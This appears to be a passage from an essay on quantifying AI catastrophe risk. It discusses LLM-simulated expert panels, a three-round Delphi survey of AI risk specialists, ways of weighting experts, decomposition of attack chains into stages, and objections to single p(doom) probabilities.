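Simulated experts would make it easier to fill in a large risk model, if their answers are accurate. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested panels of five, each a language model with a different professional persona. In the first test, the panel saw various AI agents' scores on three hacking benchmarks, with one score hidden, and estimated the missing score. The two most advanced models' estimates correlated at 0.91 to 0.98 with the true scores, with average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Most of the accuracy disappeared when the researchers removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, so the panels were using what they knew about each agent.

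The second test repeated three studies that had used human experts. In one, two human panels differed by an average of 16.6 points. GPT-5.1 differed from the first panel by 5.0 points, and Claude Opus 4.1 by 12.8. Agreement was good near known baselines and worse for distant extrapolations and open-ended counts, which are the inputs that matter most for a catastrophe.

A poorly framed question misled the models, as it can mislead people. The briefing for a ransomware question gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The question asked how much victims pay when they do pay, but most of the simulated experts started from the product of the two figures, $165,000. The researchers found the mistake by reading the models' reasoning, then reworded the question and ran it again. Repeating the question with a human panel would have been slow and expensive.

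The models' ranges were much less reliable than their central estimates, containing the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Five personas on one model are also a poor substitute for five experts. Their estimates differed by 2.4 points on average in the first round, and by 0.5 after they had seen a summary of one another's answers. Estimates from the same persona on two different models still differed by 4.4 points. An analyst who used the spread of the final panel's estimates as the epistemic uncertainty would greatly underestimate it.

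### What 272 experts estimated

Between September and November 2025, Saeri and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own. Of the 272 specialists in AI risk who took part, 214 completed all three rounds. For each of 24 risks, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, once assuming that current practices continue and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective countermeasures.

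| Risk | Chance of catastrophe in five years, current practices (95% interval) | With pragmatic countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |

The experts' average estimate was at least a 10% chance of catastrophe for 18 of the 24 risks under current practices. Even with countermeasures, no average fell below 5%. The intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far it might be from the truth.

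A 10% chance in five years is a frequency of about 0.02 per year. For comparison, if 400 reactors each just met Japan's objective of 1e-6 per year for a large release of radioactive material, the expected worldwide frequency of such releases would be 4e-4 per year, about a fiftieth as high.

The chance of at least one catastrophe in five years depends on how the 24 risks are related, so it cannot be found by adding the 24 figures. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance, the other six had 5%, and all were independent, it would be 89%. If the same few events accounted for all 24 risks, it could be as low as 21.5%, the highest single figure. The categories overlap, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the joint probability. Splitting the subject into 24 parts may also have raised the estimates, as it does when an analyst gives every empty category its own Jeffreys mean.

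The panel's estimates may also be biased upwards because some experts nominated themselves and each estimated severity only for risks in their own field, which left between 34 and 163 answers per risk. Forecasting tournaments have produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for a far worse event, the deaths of some 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies.

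### Scoring the experts

Performance weighting should be easier for AI than for earthquakes, because many questions about AI resolve within months. An analyst could ask experts to predict next year's benchmark scores, the number of reported incidents, or losses from ransomware. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists over forecasters with a proven record because assessing the 24 risks required technical knowledge, but they accept that forecasters might be better calibrated. Murray and colleagues checked whether the experts furthest from the group's average also gave the widest ranges. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts, with a mean of 0.38. This suggests some were overconfident, but comparing experts with the group's average can't detect an error the whole group shares.

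Accurate forecasts of benchmark scores would show that an expert understands how fast capabilities grow, but they would be much weaker evidence that the expert can predict whether someone will misuse a capability or whether defences will hold. A sensible compromise would be to weight experts by the accuracy of these forecasts when the question is about capability growth, and equally when it is about misuse or defences.

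Waiting a few years will not settle the largest disagreement. In the study Lohn cites, the concerned group put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. If the risk were spread evenly over the years, the concerned group's estimate would imply a 98% chance of no extinction over five years, and the sceptics' estimate would imply a chance of more than 99.9%.

### Whether detail helps

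Analysts can estimate the probability of a catastrophe directly or by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. Using more steps creates more chances to err in the same direction. If an attack has ten stages, each with a true conditional probability of 0.7, it succeeds 2.8% of the time. An expert who estimates 0.5 for each stage gets 0.1%, which is 29 times too low, even though each estimate looks reasonable. Experts will underestimate in this way if they forget that success at one stage makes the next more likely.

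Murray and colleagues limited the detail for similar reasons. They rejected full attack trees, which map every route through a particular network, because these trees need more estimates than a panel can give and the data are too sparse to support them. The sceptics in Lohn's example also distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning, while the concerned group gave such reasoning more weight.

The main argument for a detailed model is that it helps experts find where they disagree. Two experts who estimate 20% and 0.1% may not know why they differ, but if they see that they differ by a factor of 100 on the number of capable attackers, they know what to investigate. Analysts can also update one step when new evidence appears, without a new study. Murray, Barrett and colleagues add that a numerical model can fail visibly. If it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, someone has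 to explain why. None of this means that the total is more accurate than a direct estimate. Analysts could test whether it is by asking the same experts for both kinds of estimate, for losses that next year's statistics will reveal.

### Objections to a single probability

Many experts state a "p(doom)", their probability that AI will destroy humanity or do comparable harm. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* objects that television viewers mistake this number for an estimate of how likely the event is, when it measures one person's degree of belief. The mean frequency in a PSA also measures degree of belief, but some of its inputs are counts of observed events.

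Lohn objects that a single number hides how much of it reflects ignorance. He asks for three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the catastrophe will occur, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. He calls the first number the Belief and the sum of the first and third the Plausibility. He defines the probability as the first number divided by the sum of the first two.

| Certain it will occur | Certain it will not | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
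|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.0005 | 0.9985 | 0.25 |
| 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.5005 | 0.001 |

The first two rows have the same probability, but the first describes someone who knows the odds and the second someone who knows almost nothing. The last two rows have the same Belief, but their probabilities differ by a factor of 250, so people in those positions disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe.

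Lohn names several problems with the method. Experts have less practice with these quantities than with probabilities and may be no better at estimating them. Different rules for combining experts' judgments also give different answers. Two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe can have a combined Belief of 0.03 to 0.32, depending on the rule and on how much of the remainder counts as ignorance. Getting 0.32 requires treating the experts as independent sources of evidence, which they are not if they have read the same papers.

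A PSA can already express ignorance about a frequency by giving it a wide distribution. Lohn objects that analysts can rarely justify the distribution's shape. That is fair, but readers can at least inspect the shape.

The essay *a case for nuanced risk assessment* argues for giving numerical probabilities even to events with no precedent. Numbers are more informative than words such as "unlikely", and they make it possible to see when opinions change and to track who forecasts well. Refusing to give a number also does not postpone the decision. The Ikata judges, for example, had to rule without one.

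Some decisions can be made even when the estimated frequency spans a very wide range. Suppose the frequency of a $100 billion catastrophe lies somewhere between 1e-4 and 0.1 per year, and a safeguard would halve it. If the safeguard costs $10 million a year, it pays for itself at any frequency above 2e-4, which is true of almost the whole range. If it costs $5 billion a year, it pays for itself only at frequencies above 0.1, so expected losses alone would not justify it.
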